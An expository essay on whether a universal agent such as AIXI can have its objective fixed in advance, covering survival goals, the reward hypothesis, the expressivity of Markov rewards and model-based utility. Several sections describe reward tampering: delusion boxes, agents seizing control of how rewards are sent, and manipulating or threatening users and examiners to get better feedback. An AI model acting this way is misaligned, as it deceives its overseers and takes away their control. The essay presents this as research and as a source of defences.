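# Can a universal agent's objective be fixed at the start? Survival, proxies and the refinement of goals

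## Universal agents, their objectives, and the goal of survival

A universal agent is a mathematical idealisation of a learner. It starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings and learns by trial and error to act well in any surroundings that a computer program could in principle generate. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, and most of the theory concerns AIXI or its close relatives.

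Such an agent needs an objective to maximise. In the standard theory, its designer fixes this objective before the agent has perceived anything, and it never changes. This works for chess, because a win is easy to score. But Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not do the same for "surviving in nature", because defining that problem well is already a challenge. An agent that begins in ignorance will also form better concepts as it learns, and a goal that its designer stated in crude terms may deserve restating in the better ones. The questions are therefore whether a fixed objective can capture a goal like survival at all, and whether an agent could refine a goal without replacing it with a different one.

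### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes the agent and its environment as taking turns. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. Nonzero rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The full sequence of actions and percepts is called the history. AIXI stores all of it because it does not assume that the latest percept contains all the relevant information.

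The agent does not know the rule by which the environment turns actions into percepts. AIXI therefore considers every computer program that could be that rule. A program stays in contention as long as it would have produced exactly the percepts seen so far, given the actions taken so far; once it would have produced anything else, it drops out. Each remaining program *q* gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another thus counts 1,024 times as much, which is Occam's razor with numbers attached. With *a*, *o* and *r* for actions, observations and rewards, *k* for the present cycle, *m* for the last cycle of the agent's life and *U* for a universal computer that runs the programs, Hutter's definition is:

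$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a given series of percepts in response to a given series of actions, and so measures how plausible that future is. The square bracket holds the total reward that future would bring, and is the only place where the goal enters the formula. The alternating sums and maximisations average over the environment's possible responses and pick the best action at every later step, in the order the steps will happen, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. AIXI then performs the first action of the best plan, which is the action with the highest expected total reward. This expectation covers all computable environments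 and gives more weight to simpler ones.

AIXI is universal in the sense that no other agent does better on average over all computable environments with these weights, but it may do badly in a particular environment. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, a first action of 0 brings a reward of 1 forever after and a first action of 1 brings nothing; in the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in has to guess, and a wrong guess, like a mistake that kills the agent, cannot be corrected by later learning.

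No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter called it limit-computable in 2012, meaning that a program could print successive guesses at the right action and eventually settle on the correct one, although nobody could tell when it had settled. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable by default, for two reasons. It is hard to determine whether two actions tie for best, and the older definition of expected reward over an unlimited future assumes that the agent survives forever. With a different definition, a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

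Cruder approximations of AIXI do run, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run by predicting its own future rewards directly, with no model of the environment. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe the field as active and list its open problems, one of which bears on survival. AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable environments, so it does not occur in any of them and cannot treat itself as part of the world. It is not obvious how such an agent could represent the destruction of its own hardware, though Genewein and colleagues report recent work on universal agents that are part of their environments.

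### Reward, utility, value and proxy

Several words for what an agent is after are easy to confuse. The example of a robot whose builders want it to stay alive, meaning in working order, helps to distinguish them. Hutter imagines a very similar robot, with a humanoid body and AIXI for a brain.

Reward is a number the agent receives with each percept. Like the camera image, it comes from outside the agent. In Hutter's robot, it combines battery level and the condition of the body parts with praise or punishment from teachers. If reward were battery level alone, the robot would receive 0.5 in every cycle when its battery was half full.

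A utility function, by contrast, is a rule inside the agent that assigns a number to histories or to states of its world model, which is its learned account of what causes its percepts. The robot's rule might count the cycles in which its cameras showed all its limbs moving, so nobody would have to send it a reward. Adding up rewards is only one such rule. Standard AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it by replacing the reward sum with a much wider class of utility functions. This raises the question of how to assign utility to histories that stop, since some programs in AIXI's mixture predict only finitely many percepts and some authors interpret the missing probability as a chance of death.

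Value, in the formal sense, is the total reward or utility that the agent expects from a situation onwards. Two robots with half-full batteries receive the same reward now, but the one next to its charger has the higher value. Wyeth and Hutter give a small abstract example that can be restated in terms of the robot. In every cycle the robot can do light work for a reward of 1 or heavy work for a reward of 2, but heavy work carries an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Later rewards count for less, with a weight of 1/2 on the first, 1/4 on the next, and so on. Light work for ever is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which comes to 1. Heavy work for ever is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which comes to 2/3. An agent that knows the odds will therefore stick to light work and survive. But this caution depends on the sizes of the rewards. If the reward for heavy work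 rises from 2 to 4, its value becomes 4/3, and the same agent accepts an even chance of destruction in every cycle.

A proxy objective stands in for the intended goal when nobody can measure that goal or write it down. For example, a robot's battery level can be a proxy for its survival. Keeping the battery charged usually helps the robot survive, but if the building is on fire, a fully charged robot that stays on its charger still earns the highest reward available, even though the fire may destroy it.

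The original papers use the term "value function" in two senses. Hutter uses it for the expected total just described, while Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, use it for the objective itself, which the agent sets out to maximise. When they criticise an "invariable value function", they are therefore criticising a fixed objective.

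### The argument from survival

Potapov and colleagues make that complaint in a few paragraphs of a paper that lays out a research program. They want to make universal agents practical by adding perception, planning, memory and other human faculties to a model like AIXI. These faculties would be built-in biases that speed up learning without ruling out anything the agent could otherwise learn. They count motivation among the difficult questions. To them, a fixed objective seems to make the agent less universal, and they use survival to show why.

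Potapov and colleagues begin with the most direct objective available. If only survival counts, the objective has two values, "alive" and "dead". This is close to useless for a single agent trying to learn from experience. The value has been "alive" in every cycle of its life so far, whether it was resting or walking along the edge of a cliff, so nothing in its history separates prudence from recklessness. Death would reveal the difference, but the agent cannot learn from its own death. Potapov and colleagues frame this as a problem of prediction, since a lone agent without specific prior knowledge cannot predict a dead state it has never encountered. They say that only the evolution of many agents can optimise such an objective. Evolution does not require any individual to understand the danger, because the reckless die and the others reproduce.

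The claim about prediction is questionable for an agent that weighs every computable environment, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) has since given a formal treatment of death that bears on it. But part of the worry doesn't depend on that claim. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. Maintaining itself would have earned it more reward, and a reward maximiser would discover this in the long run, but the robot dies before it has had time to learn.

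Evolved creatures get round this with signals that arrive earlier. On Potapov and colleagues' account, pain signals that an animal is getting nearer to the dead state, and pleasure that it is moving away. They also treat other emotions, such as curiosity, as heuristics that help intelligence learn good survival strategies faster. An agent without built-in curiosity might work out for itself that seeking knowledge helps it survive, but it would have to stay alive until then, which is a reason to put curiosity into the objective from the start.

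These heuristics also fail when an animal has to turn away from something pleasant to stay alive, or go through pain, as a person does in agreeing to an operation. Potapov and colleagues hold that only an abstract fear of death makes this possible, by overriding the signals of pleasure and pain. A newborn agent has no such fear because it has no concept of death yet. They therefore remark that it is "very difficult to specify a good value function prior to intelligence", since the designer has to write the objective before the agent has the concepts needed to state a good one.

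Adding more heuristics does not solve this problem. An agent whose objective consists of pain, pleasure and curiosity is motivated to maximise that objective, and tries to survive only to the extent that survival helps it do so. This is the best-supported step in the argument because it follows from what maximising means. The robot that switches to heavy work once the reward is high enough is an example. Potapov and colleagues contrast such an agent with natural intelligence, which in their view does not maximise any given function and is itself "one large survival heuristic".

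They say that friendliness towards humans, like survival, cannot be specified precisely in advance as an objective external to an unbiased intelligence. So an artificial general intelligence must either be heavily biased from the start or learn better objectives during its life. They see society as a possible source of these objectives, since it accumulates complicated objectives in the form of ethics and passes them on. An unbiased universal agent could, given time, learn to pick up models and search methods from other people, but they caution that this may not be true of objectives.

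The weak point in the argument by Potapov and colleagues is its generalisation. They find a two-valued objective and a family of bodily signals inadequate, and infer without proof that no precise specification is possible. They do not consider an objective stated in terms of the agent's own world model, where "dead" might be a state that the agent can predict without having been in it. Hutter draws a milder conclusion from nearly the same facts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* grants that an embodied robot cannot start from scratch, and lists what keeps young animals alive: reflexes, innate behaviour, an internal reward tied to the condition of their organs, and a protected childhood. Hutter treats these as supports that carry a reward maximiser through its early life without changing its objective. In 2012 he still listed as an open question whether an agent can learn self-preservation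 or needs parts of it to be innate. Such supports address the worry that the agent will die before it has learned anything, but they do not narrow the gap between the proxy and the goal.

Researchers have responded to the problem in five ways. One view is that a fixed reward is enough, because an agent has to stay in working order to keep collecting reward. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), keeps the objective fixed but defines it over the agent's learned model of the world. Others would fix only the rule by which the agent learns from evidence what its goal is. Potapov and Rodionov, who had co-written the survival argument, proposed in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that built-in rewards should only start the learning of values. Finally, some take up the remark about evolution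 and let selection over many agents set the reward that each agent maximises in its own lifetime.

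## The view that a fixed reward is enough

People who hold this view agree that "stay alive" is hard to write down as an objective, but they think nobody has to, because an agent that can collect reward only while it is functioning has a reason to keep itself functioning, whatever the reward is for. The view comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to obtain more reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated its central assumption, the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

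The reward stays fixed because it belongs to the problem and not to the agent. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, define a reinforcement learning problem by an environment, a reward signal within that environment, and a way of totalling the rewards. Only the part that makes decisions counts as the agent, so a robot's body and battery belong to the environment. As the agent learns, it can change its plans, its predictions and its concepts, but the standard that makes a plan good or bad lies outside it. (It might still interfere with the signal, as in thought experiments about a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own perceptions.)

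### How one reward could produce many abilities

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose the "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This hypothesis is about what an agent becomes in pursuing just one goal, and they distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a reward can express every goal.

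"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To eat well in a real forest, it must tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals that might steal them. Nobody has to give the squirrel separate goals for perception, memory or social skill, because it needs all of them to eat well. Even a pointless reward might be enough to produce a wide range of abilities. An agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects would do better if it understood tides, used vehicles and persuaded people to help, and it might even found a pebble-collecting company.

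Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward based only on the result of each game. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, without a separate reward for either. The same method worked in chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues admit that such examples are far narrower than the world an animal faces. They offer no guarantee about how fast an agent would learn and call the wider claim a conjecture.

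Even if the conjecture is true, it does not settle the question about goals. Silver and colleagues stress that many different rewards would produce similar abilities, so we can tell little from an agent's abilities about whether it has the right reward. The head of the pebble company, for example, would be highly intelligent but care only about pebbles.

### Staying alive to collect reward

Silver and colleagues mention survival and battery life as possible rewards. But a reward of 1 for every cycle in which the agent is alive would be as uninformative as the two-valued objective that Potapov and colleagues criticised, and Silver and colleagues hold that learning over a long life is impossible without feedback along the way. Rewarding the agent for collecting pebbles is a more promising way to get it to learn to survive. The number of pebbles varies, so the agent can learn which actions bring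 more of them, and it can then work out that it will collect none if it breaks.

Suppose that a robot expects to collect one pebble a day, and that climbing a cliff would yield ten extra pebbles at a 1% risk of destruction. If the robot has 5,000 days left, its expected loss from the climb is 50 pebbles, so it doesn't climb. If it has 100 days left, the expected loss is only one pebble, so it climbs. The robot is cautious only to the extent that it has future reward to lose, and in its last cycle it has no reason to preserve itself. The sign of the rewards also matters. If death counts as zero and every reward is negative, a reward maximiser does best to die early, a case that Martin, Everitt and Hutter treat formally.

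This reasoning also answers one of the arguments from survival. Potapov and colleagues held that only an abstract fear of death could make a person go through a painful operation. But an agent that maximises its total future reward will accept a day of low reward in exchange for many years of high reward, provided that its world model predicts both, so it needs foresight but no separate fear of death. Similarly, Hutter thinks AIXI probably would not take drugs, by which he means hacking its own reward system, because an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run.

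However, an agent cannot always learn foresight in time. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, and Silver and colleagues accept that such an animal needs innate knowledge. Evolution supplies this knowledge in nature. A designer would have to supply it in a machine, much like the innate supports that Hutter lists, but could leave the reward unchanged.

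### Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis is a claim about every goal, so a single goal that no reward can express would refute it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to establish exactly which goals qualify. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries that lead to different histories. Four of their conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

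- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both A and B, with the same probability, does not change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

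Preferences that meet these four conditions behave as if the agent were maximising the expected value of some utility function *u* over histories. A reward is then easy to construct: after each step, pay the agent the amount by which that step raised *u*. The payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, which the literature calls a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward *r* and a discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, such that

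$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *t* is a single step (an observation and an action), and *t*·*h* is the history that starts with *t* and continues with *h*. The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The first step can therefore reduce the difference in value between two continuations, but it cannot reverse which is better.

Two plausible goals concerning survival break the earlier conditions. One puts survival strictly first and counts pebbles only to break ties. Being alive with pebbles is then better than being alive without them, which is better than being dead. This ranking violates continuity because no gamble between being alive with pebbles and being dead is exactly as good as being alive without pebbles, since even the smallest risk of death makes the gamble worse.

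The other goal is to collect as many pebbles as possible while keeping the chance of destruction at or below 1%. Suppose a risky trip brings 100 pebbles but has a 5% chance of destroying the robot and losing the pebbles, while a safe trip brings one pebble. The robot must choose the safe trip. Now suppose that whichever trip it chooses has only a 10% chance of going ahead, and that otherwise the robot stays at home. The risky plan now has a 0.5% chance of destruction, which is within the limit, and brings 9.5 pebbles on average, compared with 0.1 for the safe plan. The robot's preference has reversed even though the chance of staying at home is the same under both plans, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

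A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that such goals are unreasonable. Someone who always put survival first would never cross a road to collect a prize. People accept small risks for other goods, and a large but finite penalty for death can represent that. The reply is persuasive for survival, but less so for goals that a person cannot rank against each other. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosophical view that justice and mercy may be incomparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a reward can encode only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared.

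### The "exclusive or" example

A different limit appears when the goal concerns how actions fit together. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to carry out a task. Bob follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of his environment. Alice may state her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. The rankings may be partial. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

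Their clearest case has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or". For a household version, imagine a robot that passes through two rooms, one after the other, and can switch on the lamp in each room or leave it off. Its owner wants exactly one lamp on and does not mind which. The robot's state is simply the room it is in. Let switching the lamp on earn *x*₁ in the first room and *x*₂ in the second, and let leaving it off earn *y*₁ and *y*₂. The two acceptable policies then earn *x*₁ + *y*₂ and *y*₁ + *x*₂, while the unacceptable ones, with both lamps on or both off, earn *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₁ + *y*₂. But

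$$(x_1+y_2)+(y_1+x_2)=(x_1+x_2)+(y_1+y_2)$$

If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, the two unacceptable ones must too, because each pair has the same combined total and no policy can exceed the maximum. Equivalently, if both acceptable policies are optimal, each action is optimal in each room, and so is any combination of those actions. The preference also violates the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues, because whether the second lamp should be on depends on what the robot did with the first.

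Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and computing whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The lamp task is therefore not an isolated case. But a random set of policies is rarely a goal that anyone has, so the experiment cannot show how often a reward would fail to express a real goal.

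The difficulty disappears if the reward can depend on the past. If the robot's state records what it did in the first room, the owner can give a reward of 1 whenever the second lamp differs from the first. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, can express an "exclusive or" task. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how events unfold over time, can express it too. But the paper also describes a ranking of policies that an ordinary Markov reward can express and temporal logic cannot.

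A reward that may depend on the entire history is the most flexible kind, but also the hardest to compute. With ten possible observations and two actions, there are 20 possible steps in each cycle and about ten trillion possible histories after ten cycles. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute them. AIXI can handle them because it remembers everything and considers programs that may generate rewards by any computable rule. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the results relating goals to rewards typically rest on Markov assumptions that do not apply to universal agents. The lamp example is therefore not an objection to using rewards for a universal agent, since the difficulty lies in supplying the reward. However, letting the reward depend on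 history does not help with the two survival goals that broke continuity and independence, because a history-based reward still has to satisfy the first four conditions.

### Why a suitable reward may be impossible to find in advance

The theorems establish when a suitable reward exists, but a designer needs the stronger claim that somebody can find it before the agent has learned anything. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show how easy it can be to prove that a reward exists. If the goal is to follow a particular policy, the reward can be +1 whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does not. So a reward for perfect prudence exists, but to write it down, the designer would have to know the prudent action in every situation, and would then hardly need an agent that learns.

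Abel and colleagues give a more encouraging result. If Alice knows Bob's environment completely and it is finite, an efficient algorithm either finds a Markov reward that expresses her task or reports that none exists. But they also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. If Alice does not know which environment Bob will enter, she may therefore be unable to choose a reward that works. This proof covers Markov rewards in finite environments and does not carry over directly to AIXI. It still suggests a weakness, because a universal agent is meant for exactly the case in which nobody knows the environment beforehand.

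Finding a reward is also hard when a single number has to serve several purposes. *Reward Is Not Enough* considers how to reward a young songbird for learning its song. The bird could get more reward for singing better, but it must also decide when to practise and when to look for food. A reward large enough to keep it practising may also keep it singing when it ought to eat. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response to Silver and colleagues, makes the related case for rewards that consist of several numbers. A single reward could still work in principle if it depended on the bird's hunger, but the designer would then have to weigh food against song correctly in every circumstance.

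Silver and colleagues answer this by leaving part of the judgement to people. A person can give the reward by approving or disapproving of what the agent does as it goes along, so the reward can express even a goal like "I'll know it when I see it". The designer then no longer has to state the goal in advance, but relies on the people who give the feedback.

### Letting users adjust the reward

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton developed this idea in a paper on the "era of experience". They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, and they want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world instead of people's prior judgements of what will work. If a user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be their exam results. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and these reports would change which measurements the reward function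 uses and how it combines them. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals below. A little human feedback could then guide much independent learning. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also suggest that such agents could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust.

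Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that Silver and Sutton's plan leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. An agent that maximises exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. If the user's satisfaction also counts, that may no longer work, but the agent can gain by pressing the user into giving good feedback or by exploiting the way the system measures it. Hutter had already noted that a reward maximiser like AIXI might manipulate or threaten its teacher. The objection is strongest against an agent that is good at predicting and influencing people, which is the kind Silver and Sutton hope to build. They could reply that users will notice manipulation and correct the reward, but this works only while users can still detect it. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* adds that Silver and Sutton do not explain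 which signal should take priority when two conflict.

Byrnes does not reject fixed rewards in general. In the discussion below his post, he describes the human brain as a reinforcement learner whose built-in reward function has many terms, including pain, hunger and a drive to be liked and admired. One commenter cited a captured revolutionary who dies under torture without giving up a secret, and suggested that people acquire goals that become locked in and override reward. Byrnes answered that admiration is also a reward and may outweigh the pain. His answer competes directly with Potapov and colleagues' account of how people override pleasure and pain, but it is hard to test, because a reward function with enough terms can fit almost any behavior. Byrnes suggests that human-like social drives might be a better basis for an AI's reward than the measurements Silver and Sutton propose, though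 he does not present this as a finished plan.

Silver and Sutton's proposal still has a fixed objective, but at a higher level than before. The weight on exam results may change from month to month, but the aim of earning good feedback from the user stays the same. AIXI would treat the user as part of the environment, and the way the user revises the reward as a regularity to predict and, where that increases reward, to influence, rather than as a change of objective. The refinement of the goal therefore happens in the user's mind. If a robot's owner comes to see that "working order" should include the robot's memory as well as its limbs, the owner can change the reward accordingly. But if the robot forms the better concept first, it has no reason to adopt it as a goal unless doing so earns better feedback.

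## The view that utility should be a fixed function of the agent's world model

A reward reaches the agent through the same channel as its camera images, so an agent that controls the channel also controls the reward. People who hold this second view want the objective to depend on the state of the world, not on what the agent perceives. No agent has direct access to that state, so they use the closest substitute, the agent's learned world model. The designer still fixes the objective at the start, but writes it as a rule about people, robots or batteries, and the agent applies that rule to whatever its model contains.

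The main argument for this view is a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a box that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything. The box represents any way a capable agent might gain control of its inputs, such as rewiring a sensor.

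They then consider four agents. Each weighs all computable environments, as AIXI does, and they differ only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future:

- The reward-seeking agent maximises the rewards it will receive over a fixed number of future steps. AIXI is an agent of this kind.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves what this is worth.
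- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to have ruled out as many candidate environments as possible by some future step, with each candidate counted by its prior weight.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the probability that the reward-seeker assigns to the existence of a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least *P* per step, because a real box can show a reward of 1 every time. If it doesn't, it can expect at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes generously that a world without a box would give it a perfect reward. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

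$$P>Pr+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. A more successful agent therefore needs more evidence before it cheats, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work is perfect. Both estimates are biased against the box, so the agent may switch sooner.

Nothing in this version of the thought experiment can kill the agent, so Hutter's point that the prospect of an early death would deter AIXI from hacking its own reward doesn't apply. The reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, which Ring and Orseau contrast with human drug use. They argue that if the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeker comes to act like an agent whose only task is to survive.

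The goal-seeker matters more for this view because it receives no reward from outside and applies its own rule, like the robot that counts moving limbs. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would count as success takes three steps to display, while doing the job takes ten. By Ring and Orseau's estimate, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2 to the power 3 − 10, or 1 in 128. Moving the rule inside the agent is therefore not enough to prevent this if the rule depends only on observations.

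The prediction-seeker uses the box to show itself something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. The knowledge-seeker has no incentive to do this, because it can learn nothing about the inner environment from a sequence it wrote itself. It might still try the box to find out what the box does, so Ring and Orseau claim only that it will not use the box consistently. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its objective is very specialised, and that people will want agents for many other purposes.

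Ring and Orseau describe their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs only where possible. They assume that the agent has explored enough to become confident that a delusion box exists, but an agent like AIXI might not, because it can settle into bad behavior early. Their claim about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows its true environment, though they expect the learning version to end up behaving similarly. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) nevertheless cites their result for AIXI to support the claim that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking".

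### Tampering with reward

The delusion box is one form of what is now called reward tampering. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), distinguishes manipulating the inputs to a reward function, rewriting the function itself, and influencing the users whose feedback trains it. It illustrates rewriting the function with a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. The settings for these rewards are on tiles in the grid, and an agent standing on one can switch it between −1 and +1, so it can arrange to earn reward for pushing rocks.

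*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says there is "no principled reason" why an advanced system could not find exploits that people can easily see. This shows only that tampering is possible. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a stronger claim about an agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards. For example, a robot's owner might send it a reward whenever the kitchen is clean. The robot may conclude that the owner was satisfied by the clean kitchen, or by the sending of the reward. Both hypotheses fit every reward so far, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second. If the robot takes the second hypothesis seriously, it has a reason to seize control of how rewards are sent.

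Good behaviour in training would not rule this out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such an agent to a bear trained with fish, where the reward mechanism is the human who hands over the fish. An AI may have no chance to tamper with its reward mechanism during training. But it could later come to see its past rewards as the output of that mechanism, and behave very differently once it could take control of the mechanism.

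In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their conclusion depends on several assumptions. One, according to Towards AI's summary of the paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, which fails for simple systems but may hold for an AI with internet access. Another is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game, including a contest with people over its reward. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the more basic question of whether trained systems try to maximise reward at all. That dispute doesn't affect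 AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

The argument also depends on the agent having no strong initial bias towards what its designers meant. Even if no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal is what counts, a low enough prior probability could keep that hypothesis from affecting the agent's plans. A designer who could build in the right interpretation would avoid the ambiguity, and Hibbard's proposal is an attempt to do this.

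### Hibbard's two-step utility function

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard starts from the way people judge things they cannot currently see. He writes that his dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model, not from what he is observing. A film gives him false observations, but he knows it is a film, so it changes his model of a make-believe world and not his model of his dogs.

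An agent could work in the same way. It would first infer a model of its environment from its history and then calculate utility from the state of that model. For the first step, Hibbard replaces AIXI's mixture of many programs with the single most probable program, which may include random choices:

$$\lambda(h):=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here *h* is the history, *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that program *q* would have produced its observations, given the agent's actions, and *ρ*(*q*) is *q*'s prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin-tossing program is even one bit shorter, its prior is twice as high, so it is chosen. After a few hundred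 observations, how well each program fits the data would matter far more than a difference of a few bits in length.

Call the winning program *q*₀. It has internal states, such as the position of an object that the agent cannot see, and the history usually leaves some doubt about them. The second step therefore takes an average:

$$u(h):=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Each *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, and *u* with subscript *q*₀ is the utility that the designer's rule assigns if *z* is what happened. In one of Hibbard's examples, the rule assigns 1 if a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the agent's model gives a 90% probability that he is healthy, the utility is 0.9.

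Suppose this agent programs a delusion box to show John Smith in perfect health. The history includes the agent's actions, so an accurate model will attribute the picture to the box, and the picture will not raise the probability that John Smith is healthy. Hibbard's result is compatible with Ring and Orseau's because their goal-seeker's rule depended only on observations.

### A lamp and a false picture

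Hibbard tests the idea in two small artificial worlds. The simpler one contains a variable that is either on or off, which can be pictured as a lamp in another room that the agent watches through a camera. The lamp takes a random setting every fourth step and stays the same in between. At each step, the agent guesses the lamp's next setting and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. The agent also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces the camera picture with one the agent chooses.

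The agent does not know at the start that there is a lamp. But if it shows itself a false picture for a step or two and then stops, the camera shows what it showed before. Something other than the picture must have kept that setting, so the agent infers a hidden variable. The designer's rule refers to "the environment variable that is observed", which now matches the lamp in the agent's model.

If the agent watches the real picture, it can predict the lamp with certainty on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so its average utility is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the false picture on, it soon loses track of the lamp, and its average falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the box alone. An agent that instead received a reward of 1 for each picture of a lit lamp would earn 0.5 on average from the real picture, so by Ring and Orseau's formula it would turn on the false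 picture by the time it was two-thirds sure that the switch worked.

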